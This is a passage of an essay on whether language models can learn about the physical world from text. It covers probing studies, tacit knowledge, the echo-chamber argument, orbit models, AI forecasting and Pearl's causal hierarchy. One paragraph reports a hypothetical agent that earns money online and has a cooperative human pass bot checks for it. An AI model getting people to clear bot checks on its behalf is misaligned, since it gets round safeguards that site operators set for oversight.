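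Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also argues against the idea that a model can only become as capable as the people who wrote its training text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he notes that some text records results that its writers could not have predicted. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The writer only has to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next, which is harder. News stories and the results sections of scientific papers are also harder to predict than to write. The experimenters who reported 612.2 °C for the new alloy did not choose that number, and perhaps none of them could have guessed it.

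Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a harder task than being a human. Commenters on his post objected that this compares a task with a level of ability, and that people also have tasks at which they could always improve. The objection still allows a weaker conclusion, that next-token prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. But training may not produce every ability it rewards. Yudkowsky says GPT models won't factor large numbers, and a results section may depend on something the rest of the paper never mentions. A model can also reduce its prediction error by memorizing the reported figure, and it can learn to predict orbits without learning the force law behind them.

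How much a model can learn by prediction therefore depends heavily on what it predicts. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares a language model with a person, who on some level is always predicting the next sensation. If the comparison is fair, both make predictions, but about different things. A person's sensations include the resistance of a stuck lid, whereas a model trained on text encounters that resistance only if someone writes about it.

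### Maps and colours from text

Large amounts of text can reveal rules that no single sentence states. For example, one mention of Chicago and Milwaukee together is little evidence of where they are. Over millions of sentences, however, people mention neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones, and a program can use the counts to estimate which cities are close. Bender and Koller argue that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people constantly have new things to communicate and the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But a learner that has found a rule doesn't need to memorize every case.

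Maps could be recovered from text before large language models existed. *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024) reports that latent semantic analysis, an early method that represents words by the contexts they appear in, produced codes for city names that reproduced a map of the United States. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti and colleagues, 2022) also describes evidence that some properties of geographical maps can be retrieved from word co-occurrences. A map built only from distances can still be rotated or flipped, but knowing the positions of three cities that are not in a line would fix the positions of all the others. Harnad's zebra example depends on the same principle, that a few connections to the world and a good set of relations can ground many other words.

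In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for geographic coordinates inside Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. They gave the models tens of thousands of place names and recorded the internal activity each name produced. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to turn that activity into latitude and longitude, and tested it on names they had held back. In the largest model, the probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in position for places around the world, but less than half for places within New York City. Similar probes recovered dates for historical figures and works of art. When Gurnee and Tegmark left entire countries out of the fitting, the probe predicted relative positions better than absolute ones, as one would expect if the models had learned how places relate to one another better than where they are.

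Ma and Narayanan list this study among the evidence that models can get meaning from text alone. The study is good evidence that the model contains the information, but weaker evidence that the model inferred it. Wikipedia gives the coordinates of many places, so the model may have read them there. The anchors also came from the true coordinates used to fit the formula.

Colour is a cleaner case, because few texts state how similar two colours look. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models of that period. Their colour data came from 51 people who each named 330 colour chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. Abdou and colleagues took the 18 most common names and computed the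 average position of the chips that people gave each name. They turned distances into similarities with

$$\text{similarity}=e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

so that two colours at distance 10 have a similarity of about 0.90, and two at distance 50 have about 0.08. Beyond that, more distance makes hardly any difference, just as green is not noticeably more unlike red than blue is.

To measure similarity in the models, the researchers put each colour name into matched sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt", then compared the models' internal codes for the names. They compared these similarities with those from human vision using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put all the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24. Ignoring ties, this means that its similarities and those from human vision put two pairs of colours in the same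 order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation. Larger versions of BERT did better than smaller ones, but fastText, a much simpler method, scored 0.23, and plain counts of neighbouring words scored between 0.11 and 0.17.

A second test probably overstates how well the models' codes match colour space. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear formula from the codes to positions in colour space, and it explained about three quarters of the variation after they subtracted the score on shuffled colours. But they represented each chip by averaging the codes of the names that the 51 people had given it. The share of people who called a chip "blue" rather than "turquoise" already reveals a lot about its colour, so even arbitrary codes for the names might have allowed a good fit. That would explain why plain word counts scored 0.70 to 0.72, almost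 as high as BERT's 0.76. The rank correlation is better evidence, and it shows a real but weak match.

The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest this is because people talk more precisely about warm colours, which are more often the colours of objects that matter to them, while cool colours are more often in the background. Colour names that occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" matched less well, since such phrases contain little information about how red looks. Abdou and colleagues also cite research showing that people blind from birth have a striking understanding of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. They evidently didn't get this knowledge by seeing, though they differ from a text-only learner because they touch objects and talk with sighted people.

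Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked how much contact with a world a model needs once it has learned such relations. They showed models small grids written out as text, with an object on one side and the word "left" as the answer, and then tested related words such as "right". They did the same with colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, GPT-3, learned the words it was shown and several it wasn't. Patel and Pavlick suggest that text may give a large model enough conceptual structure for a few examples to ground it. Because their grids were text, linking "left" to a grid was easier than linking it to a camera image would be. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) notes that Patel and Pavlick tested transfer only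 within a domain, as from "left" to "right". It instead examines whether learning "sphere" helps to ground "round".

Researchers have since found that language models and image models trained separately resemble each other closely enough that a linear map fitted on known image-word pairs can often match an image to its word. The resemblance grows as language models get larger. Photographs with no connection to the text might therefore help, though Bender and Koller had used them as an example of data that would not. Someone still has to supply the first image-word pairs.

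### Senses and movement

Colour and geography may be unusually favourable subjects, since people write about both a lot. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared models with people over a much wider range. They used about 4,400 words that large groups of people had rated on, for instance, how pleasant the thing is, how strongly they experience it by smell, and how much they use their hands with it. They asked several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, for the same ratings. The models' ratings resembled people's most on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less on sensory features, and least on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision.

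Abdou and colleagues cite two older studies, from 2017 and 2020, that found a similar pattern, with text-based systems capturing encyclopedic facts better than perceptual ones. But the models Xu and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and current ones train on far more images, video and sound, so the size of the gap in 2025 is not a reliable guide to its size now. The order is more likely to last, because cameras and microphones can add sight and sound to the training data, but few people record the pressure on their fingertips.

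Agreement with people's ratings also measures physical knowledge only indirectly. A model can report that people use their hands with scissors because many texts imply it, without having any of the information needed to cut along a line.

### What people do not write down

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Bender and Koller's example is that people seldom mention four-legged dogs, so counting phrases would give a poor estimate of how many legs dogs have. Abdou and colleagues describe a study in which researchers took every Wikipedia sentence where one of 11 colour words described a noun, hid the colour word and had models fill it in. The models partly succeeded but tended to over-generalize. This kind of omission is probably the easiest to make up for, because a fact too obvious to state usually affects many sentences that people do write, such as those about a dog that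 has lost a leg.

People leave some things out of their writing because they can't put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and surgery on mice depends on it. Neuroscientists implant tiny lenses in a mouse's brain to watch its neurons, and positioning the head a few millimetres off ruins the experiment. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) includes an interview with Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has done this operation hundreds of times. Surgeons navigate by the bregma, a point where two seams in the skull meet, but it differs from mouse to mouse. Chahyadinata had been training an undergraduate and kept failing to explain how she finds the target. She sometimes just sees that the lens should go further to one side. A published method would give the coordinates relative to the bregma but omit this adjustment, because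 the surgeon can't state the rule behind it.

Other kinds of records might still contain her skill. A camera could film the skull, an instrument could log where she put the lens, and a later scan could show whether she had hit the target. A model might learn the adjustment from a few thousand such records without anyone describing it. Michelle Lee, whose company Medra AI uses general-purpose robots for laboratory work, told Nautilus that she wants scientists to teach a robot as they would a research assistant, by watching it work and telling it to go deeper or try again. These verbal corrections make sense only alongside the movement that prompted them. Recording a skill may be easier than reproducing it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told the magazine that researchers are "not even close" to replicating human dexterity.

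Failed trials are a different kind of omission, because researchers could describe them but often don't publish them. Suppose that metallurgists try 100 additives to strengthen an alloy, and 10 of them work. Their experiments detect 8 of those 10 but also produce false positives for 5% of the 90 useless ones, which is between 4 and 5. If they publish only successes, the literature will contain 12 or 13 reported successes, more than a third of them false, and nothing about the other 87 or so additives. A language model trained on these papers will learn to expect a new additive to work, which helps it predict what the next paper will report but makes it badly overestimate the chance that the next additive metallurgists try will strengthen the alloy.

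Training on records of failed experiments can help. In 2016 a team led by chemists at Haverford College reported in *Nature* that it had trained a model on reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including many unpublished failures. The conditions the model recommended for growing new crystals succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chemists chose by intuition. The notebooks were human writing too, so in this case the missing information had been written down but not published.

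Written records leave out what nobody thought to measure. Nineteenth-century doctors sometimes transfused blood between people, and some patients recovered while others died. The doctors' case notes included these outcomes but not the blood groups, because nobody knew blood groups existed. A very good reader of the notes might have suspected a hidden difference between donors, but someone still had to mix blood samples and see which ones clumped, as Karl Landsteiner did around 1900, to find out which donor suited which patient.

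*Human Simulation Computation* (Su, 2026) argues that writing also omits the thinking behind it, because language is a product of thought and a model can learn language without learning how to think. The argument is theoretical and probably too sweeping, since textbooks and worked proofs set out methods in detail. But it fits polished prose. A scientist may spend a week on a paragraph and delete every false start, so the model is trained only on the conclusion she settled on.

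### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that an intelligent system needs grounding but not a body, and they leave open whether text alone can provide that grounding. Part of their case is easy to accept, since a thermometer wired to a computer connects the reading "612" to a melting sample without being a body.

They also answer the worry that digital data are too coarse to represent a continuous world. According to a standard theorem, a computer can reconstruct a continuous signal exactly if it takes readings more than twice as often as the signal's fastest component repeats. For a vibration with no component faster than 10 cycles per second, slightly more than 20 readings per second are enough. This is a good answer to the worry about coarseness, but it doesn't help with quantities the sensor doesn't measure, such as the temperature of the coffee in the Cambridge webcam's pictures.

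A larger problem is that Ma and Narayanan count human ratings of a model's answers as grounding, because a preference gives the model a standard of better and worse from outside its own symbols. Ratings can teach the model which answers people like. But a rater who has never melted the alloy can connect "612" only to her own expectations, so a system could be grounded in their sense and still have no contact with the metal.

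Ma and Narayanan's example of intelligence without a body is a software agent that tries to earn money online. It sells code and data processing, and a cooperative human follows its instructions when it needs to transfer money or pass a bot check. The helper has a body, but that hardly matters when the job is to click a button. In Chahyadinata's laboratory, the helper would have to place the lens, and the agent could not give instructions for an adjustment that she can't explain. Ma and Narayanan maintain that a system could in theory learn physical intuition from enough images and sound, but they concede that a body may be the only practical way to get it. That matters little for intelligence as they define it, but it is a serious limitation for an AI system meant to do laboratory work.

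## Does learning require testing predictions against reality?

A model can learn something true from a handbook without testing it, but more reading will not always show which entries are wrong. The usual way to find those errors is to make a prediction and check it, and how much the check reveals depends on the source of the answer used for comparison.

### Held-back records, forecasts and experiments

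Imagine a system trained to predict melting points from an archive of measurements on 500 alloys. Its developers could hide 50 of the measurements during training and test whether the system predicts them. They could ask it to predict the melting point of an alloy that nobody has melted before and that another laboratory will melt next month. Or they could let the system pick an alloy, predict its melting point and then melt a sample.

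Testing a system on records withheld from its training takes little time and money, and it reveals when the system has memorized the archive without finding any rule. But it can't detect an error shared by the whole archive. If every laboratory used a thermometer that read 5 degrees too high, the withheld measurements would have the same error, and a system that had learned it would score better than one that predicted the true temperatures.

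Records can also leak their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a visit from a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040, you can deduce that the answer is yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't yet know how to mark your answer. Similarly, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021, but a model that knows researchers are testing it in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search tools can leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to January–September 2024, they got a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until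 October.

Training text can leak the outcome of a question without stating it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that later events shape both the outcome and much of what people write afterwards. A model asked to predict, as of early 2023, whether a country will enter a recession that year may have been trained on articles from 2024 about the country's closed factories. The standard check for leaks compares a model's scores on events from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern that would count as a leak under the standard check. This is probably because a model's knowledge becomes more outdated as events move further from its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie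 also prove that scores alone cannot separate leaks from this effect and from real skill.

Asking a model to forecast events that haven't happened yet avoids the problem of leaked answers, because "the future cannot leak", as Zhang and Stadie put it. But the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. A model can also score well by copying human forecasters, whose opinions are often online long before the event. And forecasting tests a model only on what happens without its intervention.

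An experiment lets the investigator choose which case to test. Two rules for predicting melting points might agree to within a degree on all 500 alloys, and on the one that the other laboratory will melt next month, but differ by 30 degrees on an alloy with twice as much bismuth. It could be decades before anyone happens to melt that alloy. A system that can request the test may have its answer the same afternoon, provided that whoever reads the thermometer isn't misled by their expectations, as Pettersson's assistants were.

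### The echo-chamber argument

Silver and Sutton base their warning about an "echo chamber" on the history of science. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. An agent that learns to imitate human thought, or to match the answers of experts, inherits their flawed assumptions.
2. Such flaws have been common. An agent trained this way 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things (animism), 1,000 years ago by God, and 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics.
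3. People got beyond each of these methods of thought by interacting with the world. They made hypotheses, ran experiments, observed the results and revised their principles.
4. Today's methods of thought probably have flaws as well.

Silver and Sutton don't state the last premise outright, but they need it to conclude that an agent without grounding in real-world data will be stuck with what people currently believe.

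The third premise is the most open to dispute. It's debatable whether experiments ended animism or theistic explanations of nature, since philosophical and social changes also played a part. Silver and Sutton also list quantum mechanics as the method of 50 years ago, but physicists still use it. Newton's mechanics is a much better example, but even there some of the evidence came from old records. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity gave the right figure, and he needed no new observation to do so. A model trained only on text from before 1915 would have had the same figure available.

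The history supports Silver and Sutton's claim that a learner needs data from the world, but it gives less support to their claim that the learner must collect the data itself. "Echo chamber" seems too strong for cases like Mercury, where a careful enough reader might notice that a fact already in the record contradicts the accepted theory. It seems about right when two theories agree on everything that anyone has recorded. More thinking might show that one of them is simpler, but it can't supply the measurement that would decide between them.

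### Can a language model be surprised?

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton went further and argued that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Someone who predicts an event and then watches it has ground truth, a fact that settles whether the prediction was right. Sutton argued that a language model in conversation has no ground truth, because nothing defines the right thing to say. He also argued that an unexpected reply from the user will not change the model.

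Patel objected that in next-token prediction, a model does make a prediction and then update on the surprise. This is an accurate description of pretraining. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to something the model did.

That answer applies to a transcript of a doctor's advice, where the next token is something to imitate, but not to the text Yudkowsky pointed to, such as a paper's results section, where the next token can be an outcome. Patel's objection therefore refutes the claim that nothing ever tests a language model's predictions.

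It does not refute two of Sutton's points. The correction comes only from text, including any errors the writers share, and in a standard chatbot it stops when training ends. If the chatbot gives a metallurgist 640 °C as the melting point of her alloy, and she replies that it has just melted at 612 °C, the chatbot may well use 612 °C for the rest of the conversation. But it will give the next user 640 °C again unless the developers train it on her reply.

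### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can predict well without having learned the law that produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues demonstrated this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Johannes Kepler could predict orbits in the seventeenth century because he had found that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on objects that don't move in ellipses. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of force.

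Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and encoded the planets' positions as sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. A model with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

To find out what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias, the way a learner tends to generalize from a few examples. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion follows from its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of this state, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and compared how the copies handled new orbits. Copies that relied on the state would treat orbits in similar states alike, but these copies often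 gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

A second test was more direct. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on examples of true forces, had it predict others, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and didn't depend on distance at all. As a control, they gave a very simple learner the true masses and distances along with the same examples of forces. The formula search then found Newton's law all five times.

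Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from every solar system in the test, which left only the distance to account for. Without those forces, the test might have been unfair, because the force depends on a planet's mass but the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly does, so no record of positions could reveal that mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better. The control is less conclusive than it sounds, since it was given the state and the model had to infer it. Still, the model had plainly not inferred the state in a form that it could use.

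Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. A model trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal move. When the researchers had it reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Next-token training had rewarded the model for tracking whatever affects the next token, and it had learned little else.

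Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with planets partly to design choices. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. With just two, it was the other way round. Two positions are enough for anyone who knows the force, because over a short time step $\Delta t$

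$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{before}} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration that the force produces. They are too few to fit an ellipse to.

The version that had learned ellipses made more accurate predictions, so anyone comparing the two on held-back orbits would have chosen it over the version that had learned Newtonian forces. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding, and they speculate that only the version with forces would cope with situations unlike its training data. One such situation would be a spacecraft firing its engine, which makes it leave its ellipse. Liu and colleagues also knew to try two positions and look for a force because they already knew Newton's law. Someone studying an unknown law would not know to do this.

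Vafa and colleagues tested three general-purpose models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had presumably read Newton's law many times. They gave the models a planet's coordinates and ten true force values, without indicating that the values were forces, and had them predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and current models may do better.

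### Learning from how events turn out

Forecasting is the clearest case of learning from outcomes, because events settle each question regardless of how persuasive the forecast sounded. Training on outcomes requires a way to score probabilities, most commonly the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

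Take a day with a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% gives an average of 0.30, and saying 50% gives 0.25. In general, if the true probability is *q*, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A scoring rule like this, where only the true probability gets the best average score, is called strictly proper. The absolute difference between *p* and *y* is not proper. On the same day, it would penalize an honest forecast of 70% by 0.42 on average and a false forecast of 100% by only 0.30, so training on it would teach a model to exaggerate.

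Squaring the error also means that a small leak of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. If a model would forecast 40% without the leak and the event happens, the penalty is 0.36. A model that has weakly memorized the outcome might instead forecast 70%, halfway to the truth, for a penalty of 0.09. Zhang and Stadie show that moving halfway to the truth removes three quarters of the penalty whatever the original forecast was.

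In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to make forecasts, using the negative Brier score as the reward. They took 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and picked a random date when each question was still open. The model received news headlines from before that date and gave a probability. In a second round, they added roughly 100,000 machine-generated questions. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes. All 1,265 test forecasts dated from after the last training question had resolved.

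Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, though the final figure combines seven runs. OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time and probably much larger, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so bettors there still forecast much better than either model. In a simulation, betting one share on every question cost $433 and made a profit of $52, almost all of it from questions where the market was close to 50%.

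A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information. Even with the machine-generated questions, the outcomes in training contained no more than about 110,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes. That is too little to teach a model much about the world, so the training probably helped it use what it already knew and the information in the headlines.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from outcomes. Turtel and colleagues tried one training method that divided the rewards for each question by their spread, which shrank the rare but heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The resulting model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. In one case, it reasoned that Donald Trump was very unlikely to say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, then gave this a probability of exactly zero. Without the division, the share of these extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but that model sometimes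 produced gibberish. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model has stopped doing proper research.

Turtel and colleagues chose the headlines for their model, so it never learned what to look for. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model that does its own searching. It uses questions where the market price was between 10% and 90%, which excludes those that the crowd considered settled. The events in both projects were already over when training began, so the data are held-back records arranged by date, and the researchers had to filter them for leaked answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead describes training on live questions, whose answers nobody knows yet. That removes the leaks, but the model gets no reward until the event happens.

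### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting contests can test Sutton's claim that language models can't predict what will happen. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets and others are generated from databases of, for example, economic statistics. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still better than any AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

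The gap has since closed or nearly closed. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

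Both results call for caution. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, while the AI systems have been answering different ones, with a statistical adjustment to make the scores comparable. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point is sound. The institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by copying the market prices they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat those prices. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares tournament wins to exhibition matches.

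Even with these reservations, the results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim. The forecasting systems are built on ordinary language models, which learned mostly from text, and they predict real events about as well as the best human forecasters. His point about surprise is better supported, because much of the learning from mistakes happens at the companies, which, as Hindustan Times reports, give their systems snapshots of past data, rerun old questions and change the instructions.

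Good forecasting also does not refute the echo-chamber argument. An astronomer in 1850 could predict eclipses very accurately with Newton's mechanics without learning that the theory was wrong. Most contest questions concern events in the next few months, such as whether a state will restrict data centres, and a forecaster can do well on them without any new idea about how the world works.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies a more practical gap in how AI systems handle questions of the form "if the government does this, what will follow?" About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems have probably improved since, but these questions are also harder to learn from. If the government never takes the action, the question has no outcome, so nobody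 can score the forecast or train a model on it.

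## What acting on the world reveals that watching it cannot

Records of earlier tax cuts alone may not show forecasters what a new one will do. Governments often cut taxes because of a recession, so weak growth afterwards may come from the recession rather than the cut. Judea Pearl's theory of causation explains why the records may not separate the two, and later theorems establish how much a learner can work out from records and what it can only find out by acting.

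### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association covers what seeing one thing implies about another. Intervention covers what would happen if someone changed something, such as a shop doubling its prices. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether yesterday's customer would still have bought her toothpaste at twice the price.

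Suppose an engineer inherits an old control panel with a lamp and a valve, along with a long log of their states. *X* is 1 when the lamp is lit, and *Y* is 1 when the valve is open. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree 80% of the time:

| | Valve open (*Y* = 1) | Valve shut (*Y* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit (*X* = 1) | 40% | 10% |
| Lamp dark (*X* = 0) | 10% | 40% |

The lamp's circuit may control the valve, or the valve may switch the lamp. Both wirings produce exactly this table, and in both the valve is open in 80% of the cases where the lamp is lit. They differ if the engineer lights the lamp by hand:

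$$P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))=\begin{cases}0.8 & \text{if the lamp controls the valve}\\ 0.5 & \text{if the valve controls the lamp}\end{cases}$$

In the second case her action has no effect on the valve, which stays open half the time as before.

A million more lines of the log would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't change the odds between the two wirings. If the engineer lit the lamp 20 times, the results would usually show which wiring is right. For example, the valve opening 16 times would be about 47 times as likely if the lamp controls the valve as if it doesn't.

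A hidden timer that controls both the lamp and the valve could also have produced the table. Timestamps would help a little, since a lamp that always lights first can't be responding to the valve, but they wouldn't rule out a timer that lights the lamp and then opens the valve.

### How much records can settle

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general version of this. They represent a system by a structural causal model, which has a function for each variable that computes its value from its causes and background factors, plus probabilities for those factors. For any such model, there is another that matches it on every observation but differs on some intervention. For almost all models, there is also another that matches on every intervention but differs on some counterfactual, so even complete results from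 every possible experiment would leave some counterfactual questions open. "Almost all" means roughly that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist. For example, if the valve copied the lamp perfectly every time, experiments would settle the counterfactuals too.

Experiments can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. In a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug might recover, along with half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) works through an abstract version of this example.

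Bareinboim and colleagues also give an example in which a real effect leaves no correlation. It has four equally common kinds of patient. Two kinds take the drug, but it makes no difference to them, and one recovers while the other stays ill. The other two kinds don't take it. One recovers and would do so either way, while the other stays ill but would have recovered with the drug. In the records, 50% of patients who took the drug recovered, as did 50% of those who didn't, so it looks useless. Yet if everyone took it, 75% would recover.

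Records can even make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In another invented population from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the people who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet giving it to everyone would lower survival to 25%, while giving it to nobody would leave it at 40%. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. It looks good in the records because doctors prescribe it mainly to people with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with the resistance have high blood pressure.

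It is still possible to learn about causes from observation, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but the learner needs assumptions as well as data. Ibeling and Icard mention one sufficient set of assumptions, which is that the effects are linear, there are no hidden common causes, and the random variation doesn't follow a bell curve. For example, if *Y* is *X* plus some noise, and both *X* and the noise are spread evenly over a range, a plot of the data is a parallelogram with two vertical sides, which show that *X* causes *Y*. If both follow bell curves instead, the plot is an ellipse, which doesn't show which variable is the cause.

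Ibeling and Icard proved that no amount of experimental data can statistically verify an assumption strong enough to settle counterfactuals in general. An engineer who knows how people usually wire control panels might safely guess which way the lamp and valve work, but the log can't confirm her guess.

### How much choosing saves

Acting can also greatly reduce the data needed to learn something that passive records would eventually have revealed. Suppose a metallurgist knows only that a new alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 °C, and she can see only whether a sample has melted. She heats one sample to 500 °C, and it stays solid. She then tries 750 °C and 625 °C, and both samples melt. A fourth, heated to 562.5 °C, stays solid. Each test halves the remaining range. After ten tests, she knows that the melting point is between 611.3 and 612.3 °C, which is about 0.001 of the original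 range. If she picked temperatures at random, she would need on the order of 1,000 tests to do as well.

Dasgupta (2005) gives the general form of this comparison in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. To find a threshold with error *ε*, a learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ random examples but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones. Choosing which examples to get answers for is called active learning. It isn't always intervention, because choosing which of a million old photographs an expert should label doesn't change the scenes in them.

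The result depends on every answer being correct and on a single threshold separating the two outcomes. If the metallurgist mistakes the melted sample at 625 °C for a solid one, she will search only between 625 and 750 °C from then on. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that this kind of search works badly with even a little noise. If each reading has a 10% chance of being wrong, she can repeat every test seven times and go with the majority, which takes 70 tests and gives her about a 97% chance of reaching the right answer. But repetition won't work well if samples close to the melting point are so mushy that each reading is nearly a coin flip.

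*Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) avoids this problem by letting the learner decline to predict, for a small penalty, when it is too uncertain. The learner then doesn't waste tests on cases whose outcomes are nearly random, and it can learn from far fewer tests without the usual assumption of low noise.

Dasgupta also shows that choosing tests can lose its advantage even when the results contain no noise. Suppose an additive strengthens the alloy only in a narrow band of concentrations, a thousandth as wide as the range she could try. Until a test hits the band, each failure rules out only about a thousandth of the range, so she should expect to need around 500 tests however cleverly she chooses them. If the band covers a tenth of the range, about ten random tests will probably find it, and she can then locate its edges by halving. Choosing helps most when each result eliminates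 many possibilities, which doesn't happen in a search for one rare success.

### Counting experiments

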